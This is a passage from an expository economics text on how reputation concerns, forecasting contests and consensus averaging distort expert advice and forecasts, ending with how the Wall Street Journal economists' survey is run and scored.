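that is, when δ exceeds 0.75. If u is the value of the right repair and w the cost of the wrong one, the general threshold is (u + w)/(2u + w), as Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation in Markets*, explains.

Motorists can anticipate this. The eighth customer expects a tune-up from an honest mechanic and a new engine from a dishonest one, whatever the car needs. Either repair is wrong half the time, for an average payoff of −0.5, so the customer stays away. Seven replacements are therefore enough to end the business, and an honest mechanic who has done six is also tempted to do a tune-up when the car needs a new engine. The seventh customer stays away too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier customer, so even the first refuses to hire a mechanic who is 99% likely to be honest.

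This total collapse depends on the assumption that motorists always hire a mechanic they know is honest. Without it, some motorists may hire, but an honest mechanic's average payoff still falls toward zero as the mechanic becomes more patient.

### When a bad reputation disappears

In *When is Reputation Bad?*, Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2008) argue that the collapse happens because clients can stay away, which denies the adviser any chance to prove honest, and because every kind of service that would attract clients carries some risk of looking dishonest. The argument applies to some forecasts. If dishonest stockbrokers always say times are good, an honest one may be tempted to say times are bad when they aren't. Ely and colleagues note that the collapse need not follow if a convincing gloomy report is harder to fabricate than an honest report is to write.

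If the mechanic's diagnosis is occasionally wrong, letting later motorists see whether each repaired car worked doesn't prevent the collapse. A visible discount can prevent it by attracting customers and showing that the mechanic is honest. In the example, a discount worth more than 0.5 would attract customers even if they expected a tune-up regardless of need. Offering it would show honesty because the model's dishonest mechanic never offers discounts, though a real one might.

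Some mechanics might also do the right repair regardless of how it affects their reputation. In the example, if motorists think there is more than a one-third chance that a mechanic is like this, they will hire even if they expect all other mechanics' repairs to bear no relation to what the car needs, so business can survive. But Ely and colleagues show that when these mechanics and dishonest ones are both rare, these mechanics must be far more common than the dishonest ones to make a difference.

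Ely and Välimäki show that the losses are also avoidable when everyone involved has long-run objectives. A motorist who expects to need repeated work, unlike one passing through, has a reason to risk a bad repair to find out whom to trust.

Limiting motorists to recent repairs, as in *Bad Reputation Under Bounded And Fading Memory*, is a less promising remedy. If they can see far enough back, the market still fails, because motorists who stay away after a run of engine replacements give later motorists a reason to stay away too. A short memory prevents this only because motorists then learn too little to change their decisions. There is no memory length at which motorists learn something useful and the mechanic isn't tempted to do the wrong repair.

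### Yes men

An employee may instead tell the boss what the boss already thinks. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, traces this habit to how firms reward effort. *Why Yes Men*, a summary of the theory, describes a boss who needs to estimate a number, such as the best value for a design parameter. The boss has a rough estimate, and an employee can work to produce a better one. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can reward good work only by paying more when the employee's estimate is close to the boss's own.

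This would cause no trouble if the employee knew nothing about the boss's opinion. The boss's estimate is right on average, so the employee's best guess of it would be the honest estimate. But if the employee has a hint of what the boss thinks, the two can differ. Suppose the employee knows that the boss forecasts 2% growth next year, and the employee's honest forecast is 3% even after taking the boss's view into account. The employee still does best by reporting 2%.

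Stronger rewards for agreement therefore bring more effort but less honesty. Prendergast shows that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay altogether, and that the pressure to conform tends to centralise decisions. The yes man resembles the forecaster who shades toward the common prior, but he shades toward one person's opinion instead of what everyone expects. Morris's adviser, by contrast, may contradict a client who is inclined to buy. Kim and Ryu argue in *Yes-Men and No-Men* that subordinates may also defy a superior to look capable when only they know how good their information is.

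### Evidence from the laboratory and from garages

Direct evidence for these theories is thin. In *Is Reputation Good or Bad?*, Grosskopf and Sarin (2010) ran a laboratory experiment in which one long-term participant dealt with a series of short-term ones, and varied whether the newcomers could see the long-term participant's past choices. In principle, a visible record could help or harm that participant. It seldom did harm, and it helped less than theory predicts. When protecting their reputation conflicted with concern for others, long-term participants put others first. Many honest mechanics might therefore replace a worn-out engine even if doing so made customers suspicious.

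Schneider (2012), in *Agency Problems and Reputation in Expert Services*, sent undercover customers to garages with a test vehicle. In matched visits, they posed either as one-time customers or as people who might come back. Garages often did unnecessary work and often failed to do necessary work, and the prospect of repeat business did not significantly improve the results. This casts doubt on the idea that returning clients solve the problem. Greed and carelessness could produce the same mistakes, so the study doesn't show that honest mechanics were trying to avoid suspicion.

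Vehicle inspections in California provide clearer evidence that clients punish experts for bad news. According to *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?*, motorists were 30% more likely to return to a firm where their car had passed than to one where it had failed, and demand also responded to a firm's failure rate among all its customers. But motorists want their cars to pass even when the cars are faulty, so an inspector who passes one may simply be pleasing the customer.

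An experiment by Thaler (2025), which Hörner and Onuchic cite, is closer to the yes man's situation. Participants tailored false reports to their audience's political beliefs when they stood to gain from seeming truthful.

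## Why a contest for first place rewards exaggerated forecasts

The advisers described so far worry about what other people will conclude from their advice. A forecaster trying to finish first in a survey has the simpler aim of being closer to the outcome than anyone else. Being right is worth less when many rivals are right too, so the forecaster has to think about which numbers the others will choose.

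### Forecasters who all know the same odds

Laster and colleagues built a model in which forecasters spread out for this reason alone. The forecasters all know the same probabilities for next year's growth, have no private information, and know how many forecasters are predicting each number. Laster and colleagues defend the last assumption by noting that economists debate their views openly, and that the December forecasts in *Blue Chip Economic Indicators* are very similar to the November ones. Growth takes only certain values, as rounded official figures do, and the forecasters who predict the right value share a fixed amount of publicity.

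Suppose there are 40 forecasters, and growth will be 1%, 2% or 3% with chances of 25%, 50% and 25%. If all of them say 2%, they are right half the time and each then gets one-fortieth of the publicity, so each can expect one-eightieth overall. A forecaster who switches to 3% will be right only a quarter of the time but won't have to share, and so can expect a quarter of the publicity, or twenty times as much. Others will follow until switching no longer increases their expected share.

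A forecaster can't gain by moving from 2% to 3% when 10 forecasters say 1%, 20 say 2% and 10 say 3%, and those who are right split the publicity equally. A forecaster at 2% has a 50% chance of winning one-twentieth of the publicity, and a forecaster at 3% has a 25% chance of winning one-tenth, so both can expect one-fortieth. Anyone who moved from 2% to 3% would be the eleventh forecaster there and would expect slightly less.

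To state the rule generally, write p(f) for the chance that growth equals f, and n(f) for the number of forecasters who predict f. Each of them can expect a share p(f)/n(f) of the publicity. Forecasters leave numbers where this ratio is low for numbers where it is high, until it is the same everywhere. With N forecasters, this requires

n(f) = N · p(f).

The forecasts therefore spread out in proportion to the probabilities. All 40 economists expect growth to average 2%, but someone reading this survey would see ten predicting 1% and ten predicting 3%, and might think the profession was divided.

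### Trading accuracy against publicity

Most employers also want forecasts they can use. Laster and colleagues therefore suppose that a forecaster who predicts f when growth turns out to be x earns

v − a(f − x)² + bA,

where v is a fixed sum, A is the publicity won, and a and b show how much the employer cares about accuracy and publicity. If b is zero, everyone predicts the average, μ. If a is zero, the forecasts match the probabilities, as in the example. When both matter, a forecaster who moves away from μ loses a(f − μ)² in expected pay and has to make up for it in publicity. With P as the total value of the publicity, the number of forecasters at f is

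n(f) = P · p(f)/[k + (a/b)(f − μ)²],

where k takes whatever value makes the numbers add up to N.

Suppose the publicity is worth $300,000, forecasters receive their full share of it, and employers deduct $10,000 for each squared percentage point of error. Then 30 forecasters predict 2%, five predict 1% and five predict 3%. Those at 2% can expect $5,000 from publicity. Those at 3% can expect $15,000, but their expected deduction is $10,000 higher. Keeping all 40 at 2% would take a deduction of more than $71,000 per squared point, because the first forecaster to move to 1% or 3% would gain so much from publicity.

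Laster and colleagues compared types of employer to test the prediction that forecasters with the strongest rewards for publicity make the most extreme forecasts. A dislike of risk would keep some forecasters near the middle, because an extreme forecast usually wins nothing.

Laster and colleagues mention a rival explanation, which they call the Rolodex hypothesis. Journalists and business people may want to hear from a reliable optimist or pessimist, and so call the same forecasters every time, whether or not they turn out to be right. Those forecasters' predictions would be consistently high or consistently low. In the publicity model, by contrast, a forecaster gains from extreme forecasts only if they sometimes come true, and has no reason to prefer the same extreme every year.

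A weakness of the publicity model is that winning is pure luck. Ottaviani and Sørensen point out that if all forecasters have the same information, there is no clear reason to reward the accurate ones. The model also can't predict which forecaster will choose which number, because in the simple version every number is equally profitable. Their own model adds private signals, so winning depends partly on knowledge and each forecaster has a reason to choose a particular number.

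### A contest with private signals

The forecasters in Ottaviani and Sørensen's contest have the common prior and private signals described earlier. They submit their forecasts at the same time, and the one closest to the outcome wins. To keep the mathematics manageable, Ottaviani and Sørensen let the number of forecasters grow without limit, and let the prize grow with it so that expected winnings don't shrink to nothing. With so many forecasts, only those exactly on the mark can win, and the winners share the prize. The expected payoff from announcing f after seeing signal s is then

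q(f | s)/g(f | f).

The numerator is the probability density that the forecaster gives to growth of f, which measures how likely a forecast of f is to be right. The denominator is the density of rivals' forecasts at f when growth is f, which measures how many others will also be right.

The same ratio applies to a large contest in which nobody ties. A forecaster wins if growth lands closer to their number than to any other forecast. Where rivals are twice as dense, the range of outcomes closest to a given forecast is on average half as wide, so the chance of winning is half as large. *Forecasting and rank-order contests* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2005) analyses a contest with a limited number of entrants, and the ratio emerges as that number grows.

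The forecaster from the earlier sections has a signal of 4%, a common prior centred on 2%, and an honest forecast of 3%. If all the rivals are honest, their forecasts average 2% when growth is 2%, but only 2.5% when growth is 3%, because each rival moves only halfway from the prior to the signal. As a result, fewer rivals are right when growth is further from 2%. The number who are right at 3% growth is 61% of the number who are right at 2%, and at 4% growth it is only 14%.

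If the forecaster now raises the forecast from 3% to 3.1%, the chance of being right falls by only 1%, because 3% is the most likely outcome and the probability curve is flat at its peak. The number of rivals who would also be right falls by 10%, so the move is clearly worth making. In general, a small step away from the common prior barely reduces accuracy but immediately reduces the competition.

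Each further step away from 3% reduces the chance of being right by a larger proportion, and the expected payoff in this example is highest at 4%, the raw signal. A forecast of 4% is only 37% as likely to be right as one of 3%, but 78% fewer rivals would be right at the same time, so the expected payoff is 65% higher.

The best reply to honest rivals is the raw signal only because the signal and the prior are equally precise. In general, it puts a weight of

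τ²/(τ² + τν − ν²)

on the signal. If the common prior were one and a half times as precise as the signal, the honest forecast would be 2.8% and the best reply would be 10%. If it were more than about 1.62 times as precise, there would be no best reply at all, since any extreme forecast would do worse than a more extreme one. No economist would forecast like this, and with a limited number of rivals a forecast of 10% would hardly ever win. These numbers do show how unstable a contest full of honest forecasters would be.

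### The equilibrium forecast

Rivals have the same temptation, so the forecaster cannot count on their honesty. If they all announced their raw signals, their forecasts would scatter around the true figure in the same way whether growth was 2% or 4%, and the same number would be correct in either case. The forecaster would have no less crowded region to move into, so the best reply would be the honest 3%. In this example, announcing the raw signal is best when rivals are honest but not when they announce raw signals too, so the equilibrium lies between honesty and announcing the raw signal.

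To find it, suppose every rival announces μ + C(s − μ), using the same weight C on their own signal. If growth is f, rivals' forecasts have mean μ + C(f − μ) and variance C²/τ, so f lies (1 − C)(f − μ) away from their centre. Taking the logarithm of the payoff and dropping the constants leaves

−(τ + ν)(f − h)²/2 + τ(1 − C)²(f − μ)²/(2C²).

The first term is the cost of moving away from the honest forecast h, and the second is the benefit of moving away from the common prior. At the best forecast, one more small step adds equally to both:

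(τ + ν)(f − h) = τ(1 − C)²(f − μ)/C².

In a symmetric equilibrium, the forecaster uses the same weight as everyone else, so f − μ = C(s − μ). The honest forecast satisfies h − μ = τ(s − μ)/(τ + ν). Putting both into the condition and simplifying gives νC² = τ(1 − C), and hence

C = [√(τ² + 4ντ) − τ]/(2ν).

Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that this is the only symmetric equilibrium in which forecasts are a weighted average of signal and prior. The weight on the signal always lies between the honest weight and 1, so forecasters exaggerate but never go as far as the raw signal.

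With equal precisions, C is 0.618 and the forecaster with a signal of 4% announces 3.24%. Exaggerating more isn't worthwhile because rivals exaggerate too, so their forecasts are less crowded around 2%. Moving from 3% to 3.1% now reduces the competition by only 4%, compared with 10% when rivals were honest.

Readers who take these forecasts at face value get a mean squared error of 0.528, a smaller loss than shading causes. The damage depends heavily on how much the forecasters know:

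| Precision of the signal relative to the common prior | Honest forecast after a signal of 4% | Contest forecast | Mean squared error, honest | Mean squared error, contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-ninth | 2.20% | 2.56% | 0.90 | 1.23 |
| Equal | 3.00% | 3.24% | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Nine times | 3.80% | 3.82% | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Forecasters distort a great deal when they are poorly informed but barely at all when they are well informed, because then even their honest forecasts are close to their signals. When signals are less than about a quarter as precise as the common prior, a reader would do better to ignore the contest forecasts and assume growth of 2%, which has a mean squared error of 1. As the signals become worthless, the spread of forecasts approaches the spread of the common prior. Laster and colleagues obtained the same result for the case where only publicity matters, so their model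 describes the extreme in which no forecaster has private information.

Honest forecasters with little private information stay close to 2%, so wide disagreement among such forecasters would suggest a contest. Contest forecasts also fail the orthogonality test, because growth averages only 3% after a forecast of 3.24%.

A reader who knows the formula can infer from a forecast of 3.24% that the forecaster's signal was 4%, and then work out the honest forecast of 3%. Contestants, unlike forecasters protecting a reputation, have no reason to respond to this correction, because the prize depends only on the announced number and the outcome. In principle, then, a contest can distort every forecast without destroying any information, but to correct the forecasts, readers must know how precise the signals are and be sure that forecasters care only about winning. Forecasters who also care about their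 reputation have opposing incentives, which Marinovic and colleagues show can cancel exactly.

Exaggeration doesn't benefit forecasters as a group. Someone wins the prize whether everyone exaggerates or everyone is honest, so the average entrant's expected winnings are the same. Each forecaster exaggerates because being honest while the others exaggerate would lower their own expected winnings.

### Shops on a street

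Economists had already studied the same problem in Hotelling's 1929 location game, in which sellers choose where to set up along a street, knowing that each customer will buy from the nearest one. The customers correspond to possible outcomes, and a seller's share of them corresponds to a forecaster's chance of being closest. Ottaviani and Sørensen remarked in an early version of their paper that nobody seemed to have noticed that forecasting in a contest is a problem of this kind. In their contest, unlike Hotelling's game, each seller has some private information about where the customers are.

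The number of entrants also matters in Hotelling's game. Two sellers with the same information both set up in the middle, because if they were apart, either one could gain customers by moving toward the other. Likewise, two forecasters who know only the common prior would both say 2%. With many sellers, the middle becomes too crowded, and they spread out to match the distribution of customers. With an intermediate number of sellers, the game often has no stable arrangement unless they choose their places partly at random.

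### How far the result extends

The formula for C describes the limit with infinitely many forecasters, but real surveys have a few dozen. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's simulations of smaller winner-take-all contests, forecasts become more spread out as the number of entrants rises, so the formula may overstate the exaggeration in a small survey.

Whether a contest encourages exaggeration or caution also depends on how it distributes rewards. Exaggeration is strongest when most of the reward goes to first place, and weaker when prizes decline gradually with rank. If the contest instead punishes only the forecaster who comes last, the incentive reverses because everyone wants to avoid being the outlier. With infinitely many entrants, forecasts become extremely conservative. A survey that embarrassed its worst forecaster without recognizing its best would therefore encourage caution.

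*Forecasting and Rank-Order Contests* proves that honesty is an equilibrium when there is no prior information, provided that signals are distributed symmetrically around the truth, small errors are more likely than large ones, and a higher rank never earns less than a lower one. Without a common prior, rivals' forecasts have no shared number to cluster around. The common prior is therefore the source of both this distortion and the one caused by reputation, though the two run in opposite directions.

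Economic forecasters also face surprises that no signal could have revealed, such as an oil shock after the survey closes or an error in the official figures. These surprises push every forecaster's error in the same direction. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that even with such surprises, a forecaster gains by exaggerating if all rivals are honest. But they establish an equilibrium with exaggeration only when the common surprises are small compared with the noise in individual signals. This restriction matters for forecasts made a year ahead, which leave more time for large surprises.

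A forecaster whose rivals are honest also has an incentive to exaggerate when a contest scores several variables together, such as growth and inflation. Contests on a series of yes-or-no events need a separate analysis.

### The advantage of guessing last

Forecasters in this contest are also assumed to submit their numbers at the same time. Being able to wait is a large advantage, as *Optimal Strategies for Second Guessers* (Steele and Zidek, 1980) showed for two people who take turns guessing an unknown quantity, such as someone's weight. Each has a private hunch. The first person announces theirs truthfully, and the second hears it before guessing.

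The second guesser has the best chance of winning by guessing just beside the first number, on the side of their own hunch, rather than trying to be as accurate as possible. If their hunch is higher than the first number, they guess slightly above that number and win whenever the truth is higher still. When the two guessers' hunches are independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, this strategy wins three-quarters of the time. Half the time, the hunches fall on opposite sides of the truth, and the second guesser always wins. The other half of the time, both hunches fall on the same side, and the second guesser wins if their hunch is closer to the truth, which is an even chance.

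The strategy also works when forecasters share a common prior. Suppose one forecaster honestly announces 3%, which reveals a signal of 4%, and a rival who has yet to answer also has a signal of 4%. Combining both signals with the prior, the rival expects growth of 3.33%. Announcing that figure would win 61% of the time, but announcing 3.01% would win about 72% of the time, because it beats the first forecast whenever growth is above roughly 3%. Trying to win therefore moves the rival's forecast closer to the first one, and readers who took 3.01% at face value would miss most of what the rival had learned.

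The advantage can be larger still when contestants guess several quantities at once. Pittenger (1980) proved in *Success probabilities for second guessers* that if guesses scatter evenly in all directions around the truth, a second guesser who moves next to the first guess wins at least three-quarters of the time. For some patterns of guesses, the second guesser's chance of winning approaches 100% as the number of quantities grows.

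These results assume that the first guesser tells the truth and doesn't try to avoid being undercut. They also depend on private information, as a comparison with another guessing game shows. *Toetjes na*, by Ferguson and Genest, studies a game in which children take turns guessing a number and the closest wins the last piece of cake. The children all know the odds of each number and have no private information. With two players, each has an even chance of winning, because the first guesses the middle of the distribution and the second can do no better than guess right beside it.

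With three players, the last to guess is often worst off. If the common prior in the example has an average of 2% growth and a standard deviation of one percentage point, the first player says 1.35% and the second says 2.65%. The third player's best options are 2% or a number just outside either of the other guesses. These do equally well, but the third player wins only 26% of the time, while each of the others wins 37%. Going last therefore helps only if the earlier guesses reveal something the last player didn't already know.

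## What exaggeration and caution do to the average forecast

Many users of a survey look only at the consensus forecast, which is the average of all the forecasts. Averaging cancels much of the noise in individual signals, but it can't cancel anything the forecasters have in common. All forecasters, including honest ones, rely on the common prior.

### Why the average of honest forecasts is too cautious

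Suppose two forecasters in the earlier example, where the common prior is 2%, each have a signal of 4%. Both honestly forecast 3%, so their average is 3%. Someone who had seen both signals would forecast 3.33%, the average of the prior and the two signals. The average forecast is lower because it counts the prior twice, as if each forecaster had separate evidence for 2%.

The problem gets worse in a larger panel. With n equally well-informed forecasters, the best combination of their signals would give the prior a weight of ν/(ν + nτ), but the average of their honest forecasts still gives it ν/(ν + τ). With 40 forecasters in the example, these weights are 2.4% and 50%. The mean squared error is 0.024 for the best combination and 0.256 for the average.

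Marinovic and colleagues point out that the average also gives poorly informed forecasters too much influence. If one signal has a precision of 3 and another a precision of 1, the better signal should get three times the weight. Honest forecasters would give their signals weights of 0.75 and 0.5, so the better one counts only one and a half times as much in the average.

An average can therefore fail the orthogonality test even when every forecaster in it passes. For n honest forecasters, the covariance between the average and its error is

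−(n − 1)τ/[n(ν + τ)²],

which is negative for any panel of two or more. A researcher who tested only the consensus could mistake honest forecasters for timid ones. In the example, the same mistake is possible with contestants who exaggerate: each one's errors move with the forecasts, but the errors of their average move the opposite way.

Kim, Lim and Shaw (2001), in *The Inefficiency of the Mean Analyst Forecast as a Summary Forecast*, derived this flaw for stock analysts' earnings forecasts and proposed correcting it by adding a positive multiple of the mean's latest change to the current mean. If new private information has moved the mean from 2% to 3%, that information probably justified a larger move.

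Crowe (2010), in *Consensus Forecasts and Inefficient Information Aggregation*, looked for the flaw in growth forecasts from a number of countries. Crowe found that the consensus gave too much weight to older public information, and that irrational individual forecasters were not the cause. A simple adjustment reduced forecast errors by 5%. That gain is small compared with the one in the example, which suggests that most of the error in an actual consensus has some other source.

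### How exaggeration can help

If honest forecasts are too close to the prior once someone averages them, forecasts that exaggerate may give a better average. Suppose every forecaster reports μ + F(s − μ), with the same weight F on the signal. The average of n such forecasts has a mean squared error of

(1 − F)²/ν + F²/(nτ).

The second term comes from noise in the signals and disappears as the panel grows. In a very large panel only (1 − F)²/ν is left, and it shrinks as F approaches 1. In the example, the rules from the earlier sections compare as follows:

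| What forecasters report | Weight on the signal | Error of one forecast | Error of an average of 40 | Error of an average of very many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaded forecast | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.564 | 0.563 |
| Honest forecast | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.256 | 0.25 |
| Contest forecast | 0.618 | 0.528 | 0.155 | 0.146 |
| Raw signal | 1 | 1 | 0.025 | 0 |

Reporting the raw signal is best for a client who averages forty economists' forecasts but worst for a client who hears only one. A single contest forecast is slightly less accurate than an honest one, but an average of contest forecasts is much more accurate than an average of honest ones. The contrast is sharper when forecasters know little. If their signals are one-ninth as precise as the prior, a single contest forecast is less accurate than the common prior alone, but competing for first place lowers the error of a very large panel's average from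 0.81 to 0.51.

Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Pfeifer (2013), in *The Wisdom of Competitive Crowds*, showed that this holds generally in winner-take-all contests where each forecaster receives one signal that everyone shares and one private signal. The forecasters exaggerate their private information, which makes their average more accurate than the average of the same people's honest forecasts would be. Bergemann and Ottaviani (2022), in *Information markets and nonmarkets*, note that the exaggeration increases with the number of contestants. A larger panel therefore improves the average in two ways, by cancelling more noise and by moving the average further from the prior.

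Bergemann and Ottaviani use a contest at a livestock show in Plymouth as their example of a forecasting contest. About 800 people paid sixpence each to guess the weight of an ox after slaughter, and the closest guesses won prizes. Francis Galton reported in 1907 that the middle guess was 1,207 pounds and the true weight 1,198. The prizes gave entrants a reason to guess something other than what they believed, yet people often cite the result as proof that crowds know a lot when everyone says what they think.

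### Errors that everyone shares

The table assumes that noise in one forecaster's signal is unrelated to noise in another's. Surprises that hit every forecaster, such as an oil shock, cause errors that no amount of averaging removes. If a shared error with variance c enters every signal, a very large panel's average has a mean squared error of

(1 − F)²/ν + F²c.

Exaggeration now has a drawback for the average too, because a higher F passes on more of the shared error. In the example, suppose a fifth of the variance of each signal's noise is shared. The honest average then has an error of 0.30. Contestants in a very large contest would put a weight of 0.66 on their signals, and their average would have an error of 0.20. The best possible weight, 0.83, would reduce the error to 0.17.

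Shared errors also change how contestants behave. Ottaviani and Sørensen had argued that a small common error leaves their results essentially intact. According to Marinovic and colleagues, Lichtendahl and his co-authors partly corrected that argument by working out the exact equilibrium for correlated signals. Lichtendahl and colleagues found that as the correlation rises, forecasters stop following a fixed rule and choose their numbers partly at random. If forecasters with nearly the same information followed the same rule, their forecasts would bunch together, and anyone who moved away from the others would win more often, as with Hotelling's sellers. In the example, forecasters in a very large contest start to randomize once the shared error accounts for more than about 41% of the noise variance. The average of competitive forecasts is still more accurate in the model than the average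 of honest ones.

### How many forecasters are enough

Forecasters' actual errors have much in common. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, a working paper revised in 2026, measured how much averaging improves growth and inflation forecasts in the Survey of Professional Forecasters from 1968 to 2023. For every quarter, they drew 30,000 random groups of each size, averaged each group's forecasts and compared the errors.

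They also proved that the simulation was unnecessary. Let ρ be the average covariance between two forecasters' errors, divided by the average variance of one forecaster's errors. The mean squared error of an average of k forecasters, relative to that of a single forecaster, is then

ρ + (1 − ρ)/k.

The formula holds even if some pairs of forecasters are much more alike than others, since it uses only averages over all forecasters and pairs. Their estimates give these relative errors:

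| Forecast | 1 forecaster | 5 forecasters | 15 forecasters | Limit (ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, one quarter ahead | 1 | 0.841 | 0.815 | 0.801 |
| Growth, four quarters ahead | 1 | 0.865 | 0.842 | 0.831 |
| Inflation, one quarter ahead | 1 | 0.664 | 0.608 | 0.580 |
| Inflation, four quarters ahead | 1 | 0.704 | 0.655 | 0.630 |

For any variable, averaging five forecasters gives 80% of the possible gain from averaging, and ten gives 90%. The eleventh forecaster adds less than 2% of what the second one added. The total gain varies by variable, and even an unlimited panel would reduce the typical miss for next quarter's growth by only about 11%, compared with 24% for inflation. Diebold and colleagues suggest that this is because simple models of growth are hard to beat, so forecasters mostly agree, while inflation leaves room for many different models.

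They conclude that five to ten representative forecasters capture most of the benefit and that the survey might manage with fewer participants than it has. The conclusion is limited to representative groups because the figures are averages over all possible groups of a given size. A particular group of five can do much better or much worse than average, and a survey organiser can't know which in advance. A larger panel reduces the risk of ending up with a poor group.

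These estimates can't show whether forecasters are honest. In the example, ρ is 0.9 for shaded forecasts, 0.5 for honest ones and 0.28 for contest forecasts. A value of 0.8 for growth could come from cautious forecasters, or from honest ones who were all surprised by the same recession.

Diebold and colleagues also show that a plain average is the best weighted average when all errors have the same variance and are equally correlated. That average can still be too cautious. Suppose every honest forecast lies between 2% and 3%, but the corrected average is 3.33%. No set of positive weights adding up to one can produce that figure, because it lies outside the range of the forecasts.

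### When a larger panel makes the average worse

In the model, adding a forecaster never makes the average less accurate as long as forecasters keep the same weight on their signals. But that weight may depend on the size of the panel. Marinovic and colleagues report that adding forecasters can make the consensus less informative when forecasters underweight their private information enough, for instance because they want to be near the consensus.

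Suppose each forecaster's penalty is the squared distance from the outcome plus nine times the squared distance from the panel's average. A lone forecaster's number is the average, so she forecasts honestly, with an error of 0.5. With two members, each puts a weight of only 0.24 on the signal, and the average's error rises to 0.61. With ten, the weight is 0.11 and the error is 0.80. This happens because each forecast moves the average less in a larger panel. Staying near the average then depends more on matching the other forecasts, and the common prior is the best guide to what those will be. A reader who already knew the prior could still extract the signals from these forecasts, but a reader who relied on the survey to learn what economists think would be worse off with ten economists than with one.

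### Undoing the distortion

A reader who knows the common prior and the weight F that forecasters use can correct the average of a very large panel by dividing its distance from the prior by F and adding the result to the prior. When growth is going to be 4%, shaded forecasts average 2.5%, honest ones 3% and contest forecasts 3.24%, and the correction turns all three averages into 4%. Exaggeration therefore helps only readers who take the average at face value.

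Using the wrong rule can be worse than making no correction. A reader who mistook contest forecasts for honest ones would correct the average from 3.24% to 4.47%, which is still closer to 4%. But a reader who mistook them for shaded forecasts would correct it to 6.94%, which is further from 4% than the original average.

The correction also requires different signals to lead to different forecasts. In Marinovic and colleagues' model of forecasters who care about both reputation and winning, this holds as long as reputation counts less than the contest. With equal precisions, the weight on the signal is 0.618 when only the contest matters, falls to the honest 0.5 when reputation counts a quarter as much as the contest, and approaches zero as the two come to count equally. When the weight is close to zero, rounding can make the correction unreliable. With a weight of 0.05, a forecast that the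 economist rounded to 2.1% could come from any signal between 3% and 5%.

When reputation counts for more than that, forecasts become coarse, as in the equilibrium where forecasters say only "high" or "low". No formula can then recover an individual's signal, but with a large panel the reader can still learn something by counting how many say "high". If growth is going to be 3%, about 34 of 40 forecasters will have signals above 2% and say "high", and if it is going to be 4%, about 39 will. Above 4%, nearly everyone says "high", so the count barely distinguishes a good year from an extraordinary one. The reader must also know which published numbers mean "high", which the theory does not specify.

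Bergemann and Ottaviani describe a different approach, by Palley and Soll, in which each expert also predicts the average of the other experts' forecasts. In the example, an honest forecaster with a signal of 4% would forecast 3% and expect the others to average 2.5%, while one with a signal of 2% would answer 2% to both questions. The paired answers show what the common prior is and how much weight forecasters give it, and a reader needs both for the correction. But Bergemann and Ottaviani note that most research on combining forecasts assumes honest answers. A forecaster who distorts the first answer to win a contest or protect a reputation may also distort the second.

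## How the Wall Street Journal survey is run and scored

Readers can correct a survey for exaggeration or caution only if they know what its forecasters gain by taking part. *The Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economists is a useful case because the newspaper names every forecaster and has often ranked them. But the Journal has changed the scoring several times and has sometimes published no ranking, so the forecasters' incentives have changed too.

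### Who takes part

The Journal has published economists' forecasts since 1981, according to *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates* (Mitchell and Pearce, 2004). Mitchell and Pearce have the answers that twelve economists gave in January 1982, though some accounts say the survey began in the mid-1980s. The first survey asked only about the prime rate, a benchmark for bank loans. The Journal added Treasury bill and bond yields in 1982, and later other variables, including inflation, growth and the dollar-yen exchange rate. By July 2002 the panel had 55 members. The survey came out every January and July at first, then monthly from 2003 and quarterly from April 2021.

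The Journal prints each forecaster's name and employer. Of the 115 economists who answered at least six surveys between 1982 and 2002, 69 worked for banks or securities firms and 26 were independent forecasters. The others came mainly from industrial companies, econometric modelling firms, universities and professional associations. Jon Hilsenrath of the Journal told Mitchell and Pearce that the newspaper doesn't choose panel members by past accuracy. It wants a broad panel that includes the chief economists of the major financial institutions. The Journal is therefore unlikely to drop a forecaster over a few bad forecasts, though they might still damage the forecaster's reputation with clients.

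An invitation to join the panel is a small honour. When the Journal asked Alfredo Romero, a university economist who studies foreign investment and inequality, to join in November 2020, his university put out a news release, *N.C. A&T Deese College’s Romero Joins Wall Street Journal Economic Forecasters Panel* (Torok, 2021).

The most accurate forecasters get publicity, and accounts of the ranking mention no cash prize. Firms evidently value the publicity, because they keep using it for years. *Ian Shepherdson*, a profile by the consulting firm Pantheon Macroeconomics, calls the firm's founder a "double winner" of the Journal's annual honour and praises his "non-consensus calls". Oxford Economics' *Awards and recognition* even lists a fourth place, out of 70 economists, from the 2018 survey.

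### Adding up percentage errors

Around 2000, the Journal ranked forecasters by the sum of their percentage errors. Eisenbeis, Waggoner and Zha (2002), in *Evaluating Wall Street Journal Survey Forecasters*, describe the rule and propose a replacement. All three worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta. If f is the forecast of a variable and x its actual value, the forecaster's score is the sum, over all variables, of

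|f − x|/x,

and the lowest score wins.

Dividing each error by the actual value makes it possible to add errors in yen to errors in percentage points. But it also makes a variable's weight in the score depend on its actual value that year. Missing growth by half a percentage point counts as a 10% error when growth is 5% and as a 100% error when growth is 0.5%. In a year of very slow growth, the growth forecasts could largely determine the ranking, and if growth were zero, the score would be undefined.

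The rule also favours low forecasts. Suppose a forecaster thinks that growth of 1%, 2% and 3% are equally likely. The honest forecast is 2%, which has an expected percentage error of 44%. A forecast of 1% has an expected error of 39%, because overestimating a low number produces such a large percentage error. An economist who wanted a low score therefore had a reason to shade growth forecasts downward, whatever everyone else expected.

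### Allowing for difficulty and for related errors

Eisenbeis and colleagues wanted to penalise errors more when a variable is easy to forecast. Unemployment changes slowly, so missing it by a percentage point is worse than missing growth by the same amount. They also wanted to account for correlations between errors. Growth and unemployment usually move in opposite directions, so an economist who underestimates growth will probably overestimate unemployment, and adding the two errors together would partly count the same mistake twice.

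Their measure of a forecaster's distance from the outcome is

d² = (f − x)′Ω⁻¹(f − x),

where f and x are now lists of all the forecasts and all the outcomes, and Ω is a table of the variances and covariances of the errors. If the errors were unrelated, d² would be the sum of the squared errors, each divided by that variable's variance. For two variables with correlation r, and with errors u and v measured in standard deviations, it is

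(u² + v² − 2ruv)/(1 − r²).

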